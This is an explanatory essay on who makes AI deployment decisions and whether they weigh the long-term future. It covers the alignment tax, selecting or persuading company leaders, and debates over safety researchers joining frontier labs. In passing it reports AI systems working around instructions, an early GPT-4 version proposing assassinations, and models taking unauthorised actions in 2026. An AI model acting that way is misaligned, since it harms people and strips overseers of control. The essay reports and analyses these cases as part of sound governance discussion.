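# Influencing Who Makes AI Deployment Decisions, and Whether They Care About the Long-Term Future

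## The choice between aligned and unaligned AI, and who makes it

A deployment decision is the choice to put an AI system to use, inside the company that built it or in the wider world, or to hold it back. Suppose a company has a strong new system ready for sale, but its safety researchers have found that it sometimes works around its instructions. They think six more months of work would fix the problem. In that time, a rival will release its own system, sign up the customers and use those sales to raise money. Someone at the company has to decide whether to release the system now or wait. Some people who work on AI risk think such decisions could be improved by changing who makes them, or by changing what those people care about, above all how much they care about the long-term future.

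The possible harm is large enough to make one company's release date a public matter. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Bletchley Declaration that year, governments including those of China, the United States and the United Kingdom accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) divides these dangers into accidents, where a system acts in a way no one intends, and misuse, where someone uses it for a purpose its developer would reject. The researchers in the example are worried about an accident.

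### What alignment costs

An AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what the people responsible for it want, and unaligned if it is not. Alignment doesn't guarantee good results, because an aligned system can still misread an instruction or bungle a task. Guest and colleagues also describe a "bad principal problem", in which the person a system obeys wants to do harm and better alignment only makes that person more effective.

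Aligning a system usually takes extra work, and people in the field use the term "alignment tax" for the extra time, money or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this vocabulary developed, also includes additional computing power. In the example, the tax is six months plus whatever the rival gains in that time.

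Two extreme cases help show where the decision-maker's character could matter. If there is no tax, the aligned system is as good as the unaligned one and ready as soon, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, whatever their character. At the other extreme, which the LessWrong entry calls "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all its performance, so people must either deploy it unaligned or go without the benefits of AI. A person of strong convictions could still refuse to deploy it, but every company able to build such a system would also have to refuse, for as long as the tax stayed prohibitive. Most people who use the term expect something in between, where a delay for alignment may be a large enough disadvantage to tempt people to skip it but small enough that someone might accept it.

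The alignment tax can even be negative for some kinds of work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rewards helpfulness and decency together, since raters tend to like both. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax on creating a system this way may therefore be negative, although it becomes positive once the system is running and users complain about its refusals.

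The history of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, shows the two effects separately. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and then trained it again to be harmless. A tester who posed as a radical wanting to slow AI progress received a suggestion from the intermediate version to assassinate leaders of the field, with names and reasons. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version. The first round of training made the product worth buying, and any company would have paid for it. The second was closer to an added expense, though a firm with a reputation to protect has commercial reasons for it too. Guest and colleagues conclude that governments and foundations should fund alignment work that reduces risk far more than it adds usefulness, because companies will fund the rest anyway. By the same reasoning, the values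 of the people in charge make a difference only to safety work that does not pay for itself.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

The idea that one can either pay the tax or reduce it comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (AXRP, 2021). He presented it in a talk at EA Global 2019, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the post in which he shared the talk, describes how his research fits into the larger task of "making AI go well".

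Rohin Shah's April 2020 summary of the talk for the Alignment Newsletter presents the breakdown as a tree with three main branches: making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects on the world. Competence includes much of what a layman would call safety, including most work on reliability and on helping a system understand people. The alignment tax falls only under the second branch, which divides again.

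One approach is technical research that reduces the alignment tax. Researchers can improve the competence of algorithms they already know how to align. Or they can find a general way to align a powerful family of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning (which trains a neural network through trial and reward), so that every later improvement carries over to the aligned version. Christiano works on the second, and the lower levels of the tree break that work into its technical parts.

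The other approach is to get people to accept the disadvantages of building aligned AI. Shah suggests "convincing important actors that they should care about alignment" and adopting agreements that help rivals accept those disadvantages together. His example of such an agreement is the OpenAI Charter of 2018, in which the company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI before it did, and to help that project instead. The entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, also lists persuading individuals and coordinating groups. Coordination can have more than one benefit. In a comment under Christiano's post, Shah observed that researchers had been able to use the worry over publishing GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, both to develop ways to detect machine-written text and to practise agreeing on when to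 withhold a model.

Progress in alignment research can partly make up for decision-makers' unwillingness to accept delay, and the reverse is also true. If research cuts the six months to six weeks, the company can manage with a much less resolute chief executive. If the chief executive will accept a year's delay, the company can still release the aligned system first even if the research goes worse than hoped. So decision-makers' willingness to wait matters most if alignment proves possible but requires a long delay, and matters little if researchers make the delay short.

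Persuasion and agreements both leave the same people in their posts. Selection changes who holds the deciding positions, putting in people who would already accept the alignment tax. Value change alters what the current decision-makers care about. It is a form of persuasion, but narrower than Shah's phrase suggests, because people can come to care about alignment for several quite different reasons.

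### Four things that shape the choice

A chief executive might accept the six-month delay because she thinks the faulty system could kill her, because she cares about people born three centuries from now, because her shares would collapse after an accident, or because a regulator will block the release anyway. The outcome is the same in each case, but an outsider would have to do different things to bring it about, so it helps to separate beliefs about the risk, values, private gains and losses, and outside constraints.

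The beliefs at issue are how likely the fault is to end in disaster, whether six months will really fix it, and whether the rival's system is any safer. Two people with the same values can disagree about any of these, and evidence can bring them to agree without changing their values. Christiano relied on a similar point in 2019. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports his view that there was not yet good evidence for confident pessimism, so people's lack of worry then did not show they would be unworried when human-level AI was near. Beliefs can also be too optimistic, and a decision-maker with excellent values will still deploy an unsafe system if a misleading safety report convinces them it is safe. Guest and colleagues warn that some alignment work may create a false sense of security, and recommend outside auditors as one remedy.

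A person's values determine which outcomes matter to them and how much. They may care only about their own welfare, or also about that of customers and fellow citizens, or about that of people who do not yet exist.

Private gains and losses are those that fall on the decision-maker or the company, such as salary, shares, standing and legal liability. They are usually much smaller than the total gains and losses to society. Guest and colleagues call one result of this gap the "dangerous valley", a range of risk in which a company would deploy a system that society would be better off without. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain $10 billion from deploying a system and lose $50 billion in a disaster. On expected value, it deploys whenever it puts the chance of disaster below 20%, since 20% of $50 billion is $10 billion. Society as a whole would gain $20 billion but lose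 $2 trillion in a disaster, so for society the deployment is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1%. The valley is the range between 1% and 20%. If alignment researchers reduce the risk from 30% to 10%, they make the system three times safer, but the company now deploys it at a risk still well above society's 1% threshold.

Outside constraints remove options from whoever runs an AI company, whatever that person believes or wants. For the dangerous valley, Guest and colleagues recommend licensing that would let a regulator block a deployment that carries more risk than society will accept. They also recommend tight security around a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so that a reckless group cannot steal and deploy it.

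Values offer another way out of the valley. A chief executive who felt the whole $2 trillion as her own loss would refuse at any risk above about 1%, even without a regulator. Selection and value change both aim for this effect by acting on the second of the four determinants. Value change, when it works, leaves the other three alone. Selection is less precise because a new chief executive also brings her own beliefs and financial interests, which may lead her to decisions that whoever chose her for her values didn't expect.

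This also makes it hard to infer developers' values from their conduct. In 2026 the newsletter thezvi welcomed OpenAI's willingness to pause at least some development and invest heavily in new safeguards, but criticized the company for still treating its trouble as a practical engineering problem. If OpenAI kept its word, it accepted some alignment tax. But a firm whose product misbehaves has ordinary commercial reasons to stop and fix it, and OpenAI's leaders could have made the same choice without considering future generations.

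### Concern for the long-term future

Long-term concern means giving substantial weight, when making a choice, to people and events far in the future. It comes in degrees and doesn't require a theory. A forester who plants oaks has some of it, and a religious believer or the drafter of a constitution may too. Longtermism is the philosophical view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument for it is that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so anything that permanently spoils or ends that future would be an enormous loss. A decision-maker can have plenty of long-term concern and reject longtermism, perhaps because she gives present people priority. She can also accept longtermism in theory and ignore it when she makes decisions, so long-term concern is what would have to influence her choices about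 deployment.

Ordinary caution can look like concern for the long-term future, but it is a general dislike of taking risks, regardless of who would be harmed or how soon they would recover. A cautious executive may delay a chatbot for weeks because it gives embarrassing answers, then accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent harm because no customer has complained about it. Concern for the long-term future would tend to reverse those priorities, since embarrassment is temporary and extinction, or a lasting loss of human control over AI, would destroy humanity's future.

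A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the chief executive too, so even a wholly selfish person has some reason to accept the alignment tax, which may be enough when the danger is large and obvious. But self-interest can also be a reason to hurry. An ailing sixty-five-year-old who hopes advanced AI will bring new medicine may accept a risk that someone thinking of later generations would refuse. Concern for the long-term future doesn't always favour waiting either, because its effect depends on a person's other beliefs. Someone who cares about later generations but thinks a rival's system is more dangerous might release early to keep the rival from winning.

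### Who can approve or stop a deployment

A decision-maker, for these purposes, is a person whose consent or veto can settle a deployment decision. At the leading companies in late 2026 that description can fit people in six kinds of position:

- The chief executive sets the release date, divides staff and computing power between safety and everything else, and controls much of what the others get to hear.
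- Board directors can dismiss the chief executive or forbid a release, provided they learn of it in time and hold together, which in practice is a good deal to ask.
- Controlling shareholders, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can replace the directors, so a board's refusal lasts only as long as they put up with it.
- Key researchers and engineers can decline to finish the work, resign together or warn the public, and rivals are usually keen to hire them.
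- Cloud partners, such as Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic, supply computers that the models run on and sell access to customers, and can slow a launch by withholding either as far as their contracts allow.
- Governments can prohibit a release, delay it or attach conditions, where the law gives them the means and officials choose to use them.

Most of these people have to at least accept a public launch, so one determined objector near the top can often delay it. But a head of research can have a new model writing code or running experiments inside the company before the directors or the cloud partner have heard of it, and this use need not appear on a release calendar. Anyone hoping to improve internal deployment decisions through the people who make them would have to look below board level.

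One company's refusal to deploy a dangerous AI system doesn't bind other companies. If five companies can each build the system, refusals by four chief executives may only delay its deployment, and the fifth may be more tempted to deploy it because the others have left the market open. This is why Guest and colleagues want to limit how many actors can deploy high-risk systems on their own. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without anyone's consent, and so can anyone with the necessary computers once a company has published the weights.

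## The case for putting people who care about the long-term future in charge

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, makes the fullest recent case for selection. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) discusses an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. He argues that how well the world comes through it may depend quite sensitively on who makes the key decisions. He therefore recommends "empowering responsible actors", meaning people who are cooperative, thoughtful, humble, morally serious, competent and emotionally stable, and who act for the benefit of all society instead of seeking power for themselves.

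That list does not explicitly include concern for the long-term future, and a chief executive could have every quality on it without that concern. It matters because of the dangerous valley, where a company gains from a deployment that leaves society worse off. Customers, employees and neighbours can sue, complain or vote, but people who might live centuries from now cannot, and on the longtermist view they bear most of the loss from a permanent catastrophe. Their interests count in the decision only if someone with a vote on the release chooses to give them weight.

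Supporters of selection also expect written rules to stop giving clear answers just when the stakes are highest. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the essay that contains MacAskill's proposal, explains why. Whoever builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, has to decide whose orders or which written principles it will follow. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final decision, including when the principles are unclear or someone wants to change them. If AI soon does nearly all the economy's work, that board will at some point determine what happens next for the world, even if it chooses to hand power back. MacAskill concludes that the governance of such a project matters enormously, and would prefer a project shared by several countries or one with strong checks on it. But under any of these arrangements,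 the particular people on the board will have to use their judgement.

### Who can influence the choice now

MacAskill expects governments and the leading AI companies to matter most. Several groups outside the top posts can also affect who fills them, or how much power a given company has. Machine-learning researchers and engineers choose which companies to work for, venture capitalists choose which private companies to fund, and customers choose between products. Investigative journalists can expose bad behaviour by companies or politicians and point out who seems to be acting responsibly, and other people can share these findings on social media. Voters choose their representatives and can tell them what they think.

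Some of this influence won't last. A venture capitalist's refusal to invest can leave a young company short of money, but it has little effect on a company whose shares anyone can buy, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. Employees have more leverage for the moment. A company can't build a leading model if enough of its researchers walk out, and it can't replace them quickly, because few people have the skills. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a walkout will do the company much less harm, so threatening to resign will give employees little bargaining power. MacAskill expects the machine-learning community to lose most of its influence at that point, so anyone who hopes to use that influence to put better people in charge would need to act before then.

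Employees have begun to test this leverage. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, which would reduce their leverage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated cases in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI nevertheless began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. The employees may have gained some delay, but the unauthorised actions might have led the companies to pause even without the letter.

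### Why good decisions might multiply

MacAskill's most distinctive argument for selection rests on a simple model from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. In the model, the value of the future depends on several separate issues, such as how people treat digital minds, how they understand wellbeing and how they divide up the resources of space. Each issue independently gets a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The value of the future is the product of these scores, so a very low score on any issue makes that value very low. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a person's life. Someone with good friends and a good income but severe chronic pain may have a life closer to average than to excellent.

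With five issues, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Three out of four futures have a value below 0.034, and only one in a thousand reaches about 0.48.

In a world like this, small improvements on every issue are worth more than the same total improvement on one. Suppose someone can add a total of half a point to the issues' average scores. Adding all of it to one issue raises that issue's average to 1 and the average value of the future to about 0.06. Adding a tenth of a point to each of the five issues raises the average value of the future to about 0.08. MacAskill argues that better decision-makers would spread the improvement across issues, because the same people will handle AI takeover, new biological weapons and most of the other problems in his essay.

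He also claims, more surprisingly, that the future can become more valuable on average without anyone getting better at any single issue. If the average score on every issue stays at 0.5, but the issues are so tightly linked that they always share one score, *u*, then the value of the future is *u*⁵. The average of *u*⁵ between 0 and 1 is 1/6, or about 0.17, so linking the issues makes the future more than five times as valuable on average. This is because high scores now occur together, and most of the value in the model comes from futures where everything goes well.

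The effect is easier to see if each choice is simply right or wrong. Suppose a good future requires five choices to be right, and five people each make one, independently, with a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance that all five are right is about 3%. Now suppose one person makes all five choices, with a 40% chance of getting them all right and a 60% chance of getting them all wrong. This person is less likely than any of the five to get a given choice right, but about thirteen times as likely as the group to get all five right.

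The lone decision-maker does better only if the choices combine in a certain way. The table uses the same invented figures to show the average value of the future, where complete success counts as 1.

| How the five choices combine | Five people, each right half the time | One person, all right 40% of the time, otherwise all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only five right choices have any value | 0.03 | 0.40 |
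| Each right choice is worth a fifth | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| As in the first row, but five wrong choices lose as much as complete success gains | 0.00 | −0.20 |

MacAskill's model resembles the first row. In the second row, people can get some issues wrong and still keep much of the future's value, so the five people do better. The third row shows the effect of errors also occurring together. In the original model, the value of the future can't fall below zero, so someone who gets all five issues wrong does no more harm than someone who gets one wrong. But a future under a permanent tyranny, or one full of suffering, could be worse than no future. With these figures, the lone decision-maker's advantage disappears once complete failure is about two-thirds as bad as complete success is good.

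The argument also depends on there being a reason for one person's good choices to be correlated. If the lone decision-maker had an independent 40% chance of getting each choice right, all five would be right only 1% of the time, which is less often than with five people. A trait such as willingness to hear bad news might improve every choice, but a blind spot could equally spoil them all, with no colleague in another post to notice. The five people's good choices are probably correlated to some extent too, because heads of AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff. If their choices were as closely correlated as the lone decision-maker's, they would all be right half the time, more often than the lone decision-maker. MacAskill wants people to handle this argument with care because centralised power has a terrible record, and he lists further reasons against seeking power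 for one's own values.

Selecting better decision-makers can also help while power stays spread among several people. If better appointments raised each of the five people's chance of deciding well from 50% to 80%, the chance that all five decide well would rise from 3% to 33%. In AI deployment, the five might be chief executives of different companies, any of whom could release a system that causes a catastrophe. Replacing just one of them with someone certain to decide well would only raise the chance of a good outcome from 3% to 6%. So people who want to select better decision-makers have to improve appointments across most of the industry, or find a company whose good conduct its competitors would copy.

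### Routes into the deciding positions

The most ambitious route is to found a company, since founders can choose its leaders and first employees. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them from effective altruism, and the company had a safety team before it had a product.

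Anthropic is the most successful attempt so far, by number of people, to select for those who care about the long-term future. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and it was worth more than $1.7 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, before falling towards $1 trillion. But a company that grows from seven people to five thousand can't hire only people who share its founders' convictions. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

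Anthropic's answer to the problem of the other four chief executives is a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long LessWrong post, calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 also predicts that Anthropic won't have much of a lead to use for safety research when it matters, perhaps less than a month. In the example of the six-month alignment tax, a company with a one-month lead could not wait for the fix and still release first, however good its founders' intentions.

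Many more people could take a job at an existing company. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, has done much to encourage this. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* suggests working at the leading companies because much important safety, governance and security work happens there. The organisation has become more hesitant since it first published this advice in June 2023, and it revised the advice in May 2024 after events at the companies made it more concerned. Koehler (2024), introducing the revision, summarised the organisation's overall view as "it's complicated" and said the answer depends on the role, the type of work and the company.

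Such jobs don't usually make anyone a decision-maker, but a junior safety researcher may rise to a post that does, join colleagues in refusing to finish a product, or supply the evidence that persuades a chief executive to wait. Others take these jobs to learn. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written shortly before its author joined a safety team at a leading company, puts first the chance to see how companies really build and deploy AI, including the bureaucracy and internal politics. In his 2025 post *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines ten employees who worry seriously about catastrophe at a company that is rushed, incompetent at safety and unwilling to make much effort. They could not stop a release by themselves, but they might get the company to adopt precautions that take little effort,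 which is worth something if the alternative is none.

Nobody can count these placements reliably, because a job title doesn't reveal why someone took the job.

A third route moves people or money from a less careful company to a more careful one. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticized the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic the same month. Such a move strengthens one company's safety research and weakens the other's, so whether it helps depends on which company is more likely to build a dangerous system. Investors have tried the same thing with money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The next year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, invested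 about $500 million. FTX then collapsed in fraud, and its administrators sold the shares to the highest bidders, including a fund tied to the government of Abu Dhabi, so an investor chosen for his values held the stake for about two years.

A donor can also ask for a seat on the board. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The seat gave him one vote on who ran the company, and the grant was small compared with what OpenAI later raised.

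Fellowship programmes reach more people, at more junior levels. MATS, which began in late 2021, pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for a few months. It has trained several hundred people, many of whom now work at AI companies or independent safety organisations. In Washington, the Horizon Institute for Public Service selects people with technical knowledge and pays for them to spend a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported in October 2023 that more than a dozen fellows were in place, with money from Open Philanthropy. A fellow can brief the official who makes a decision, draft questions for a hearing, and perhaps stay on in a permanent post. Horizon says it does not tell its fellows what to advocate, and people with technical knowledge do not necessarily care about the long-term future. These programmes can count the people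 they place, but it is much harder to tell whether a fellow changed an official's decision, since the official also hears from industry, colleagues and voters.

### Should safety-minded people join the leading AI companies?

People who agree about the danger disagree sharply about joining the companies that create it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team studying risks from AI, then left to help write the principles that guide the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) carefully defends this move, even though he puts the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future in double digits and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

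Carlsmith's main reason is that a leading AI company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. Such a company can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of what it finds and support suitable regulation. He weighs this against Anthropic's contribution to the race between companies, and he feels worse about the present industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He is less sure of this judgement than he would like, but he doesn't think his decision depends on it. He knows people doing valuable safety work at institutions that he considers much more likely to be harmful overall, and he thinks they are right to be there.

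Holly Elmore, the founder of Pause AI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, rejects this way of thinking altogether. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told people who expect to influence AI companies from inside that they are deluded and should resign, even though they would give up money, prestige and the hope of fixing the problem. She responded to Carlsmith's announcement with one word, "Sellout". The interviewer who reports this in *The moral critic of the AI industry* at first felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but wondered after reading Elmore whether that was too forgiving.

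Elmore's prediction of corruption is harder to dismiss because joiners have a financial stake in the outcome. Carlsmith accepted Anthropic shares, at least for now, although he acknowledges that a decision in favour of safety could cost shareholders a lot of money. His reasons include donations, security and his family, and he plans to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall. In the discussion under his post, one Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly affected what they argued for inside the company. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Employees who plan to give their shares away still have a conflict of interest, because a higher share price means more money for the causes they support. Matching increases that incentive. According to a colleague in the same discussion, Anthropic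 will add three dollars for every dollar's worth of shares that its earlier employees donate, on up to half of their holdings.

By late 2026 the critics included people who had taken the route themselves. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, complaining that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Days later Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described former colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building. They felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they carried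 on.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) makes the most direct challenge to selection. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team there, thinks the company selects altruistic employees and leaders, and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world. But Zarkesh argues that when such people conclude they are more likely than their rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to stay ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh sees this in how Anthropic's strategy has changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on more capable AI at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later decided it was desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic had to think badly of its competitors to justify this, which made it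 harder to cooperate with them.

Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with sacrifices that a firm without such founders might not have made. It delayed its next large training run, moved many researchers from capabilities to safety and let outside evaluators work within the company. In each case Anthropic seems to have accepted an alignment tax. Yet in the same months OpenAI disclosed closely guarded information about how fast its models were improving, which Zarkesh sees as a sign of good faith, and it too took steps to pause training. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust the people who still lead it. If the two companies now make similar concessions, public pressure and alarming incidents may explain more of Anthropic's restraint than its founders' values do.

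Some people who work on safety inside AI companies have stayed and spoken publicly about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, backed up Coxon's account and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said publicly that concern rises with seniority. According to Marks, as Nolan reports, companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both statements support the case for having concerned people inside these companies, since Hubinger's and Marks's posts gave them authority and they apparently felt free to speak. But if Marks is right about seniority, the statements also suggest that having worried people in senior posts has not been enough to make a company stop.

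Another objection is that when these people join AI companies, fewer are left outside to oppose them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. He agrees that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and discourages criticism of the company, and admits that he is making the problem slightly worse. He negotiated the right to write freely about AI, except about his own work there, and says he would treat losing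 that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. Benton chose instead to work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, because the public can't restrain companies whose most advanced work it can't see.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks Anthropic has built a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture, and that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation demands. How much this matters depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could manage it if alignment mostly takes good management and people who care about the future. If alignment is much harder than that, a company would have to be willing to stop.

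Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone. A reader asked what would bring this about and quoted an interview with Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would not want to be involved in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In the more likely case, where nobody can tell what the system wants, his answer would depend on whether a pause would lead governments and other companies to act or would only get the company laughed at while the race went on. Zarkesh, who watched Anthropic make such judgements, was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that risked falling behind.

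## The case for changing the values of those already in charge

Most of the people who will decide whether a leading AI company holds back a dangerous model are already in their posts. There are perhaps a few dozen of them, and some are nearly impossible to remove. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls most of those at SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. Nobody can choose successors to such people until they leave, and powerful AI may arrive before then if it comes as soon as they expect. Anyone who wants the decision to take later generations into account would then have to change the values of the people already in charge.

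A leader who changes their mind can redirect a large company. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all employees by email to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features. Within weeks the company stopped developing Windows and had about 8,500 people look for flaws. Gates later said this cost more than $100 million. Microsoft didn't have to replace anyone to change its priorities, but computer worms had been embarrassing its customers for months, so Gates had ordinary commercial reasons to change course.

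Ray Anderson, the founder of the carpet company Interface, comes closer to a change of values. In 1994 customers were asking what Interface did for the environment, and Anderson had no answer. He read Paul Hawken's *The Ecology of Commerce* while preparing a speech, described the effect as a spear in the chest, and spent the rest of his career cutting the company's waste and emissions. The cuts also saved Interface a great deal of money, so we can't know how far he would have gone if they hadn't.

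Persuasion is also attractive when several companies can each build the dangerous system, because the leaders of all of them can read the same book, whereas selection has to succeed separately for each post.

### Beliefs, attention and values

Suppose an outsider wants the chief executive in the earlier example to accept the six-month delay. He could change her beliefs by giving her evidence that the fault is more likely to end in disaster than she thought. He could direct her attention to a problem she already believed in and cared about by getting the fault onto the agenda of a meeting she had planned to spend on pricing. Or he could change her values by getting her to care more about people who will live after her.

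Any of these might produce the delay, but some last longer than others. If she is waiting because of a belief, a reassuring safety report will end the wait, as it should if the report is right. If someone has drawn her attention to the fault, the delay may last only until something more urgent comes up. A change in values survives both the report and the distraction, because it lowers her acceptable-risk threshold, the highest chance of catastrophe at which she would still deploy. How far the threshold falls depends on what else she stands to gain or lose.

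The three are hard to tell apart from outside. Someone who has always cared a little about later generations, but never considered them in her work, may behave very differently once she does. Her colleagues could easily mistake this for a change in her values.

### A decade of persuading AI leaders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were already worried about AI when they founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg told LessWrong readers that he ranked advanced AI as the top risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Because of this concern, the founders made an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. But the company they created also did as much as any other to speed up the field.

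That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more capable than themselves, and might get only one chance to try. Bostrom also made the moral argument that extinction would prevent an astronomical number of future lives. Musk and Sam Altman, who was not yet running an AI company, both recommended the book, but in public they repeated its warning rather than its moral argument. Musk wrote that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

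In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought researchers and company founders together in Puerto Rico. Attendees drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, and thousands of people eventually signed it. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had chosen 37 research projects to fund. This was a real change in conduct, since university researchers had barely been able to get grants for this work before, but it didn't require any company to give anything up.

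The same worry then produced a second leading AI company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they launched OpenAI with several others, saying it would aim to benefit humanity as a whole and would not need to make a profit. Musk says he was also motivated by an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who did not mind if digital minds eventually replaced people and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. It is one of the few recorded disputes among AI leaders that was plainly about values, and neither man persuaded the other.

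Altman acknowledged this pattern in 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done most to publicise the danger, had also done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind to find money and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Anyone who argues that AI could end the world is also arguing that it will be immensely powerful, and a listener who is persuaded but keeps the same values has a new reason to want to build it first. Better values may not prevent this, since at Anthropic Zarkesh saw altruism itself become a reason to stay ahead.

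An open letter in March 2023 tested what persuasion could achieve once the companies were racing. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed. No leading company agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training a successor, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. Musk signed, although he had registered the AI company that became xAI earlier the same month.

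In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a policy that tied further development or release to the results of safety tests. These policies gave staff and outsiders commitments to hold the companies to. But the British government was asking companies for such policies ahead of its November summit, so the executives' change of mind can explain only part of why the companies published them.

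In October 2025, the institute proposed prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the proposal. No chief executive of a leading AI company did, although executives had signed earlier statements.

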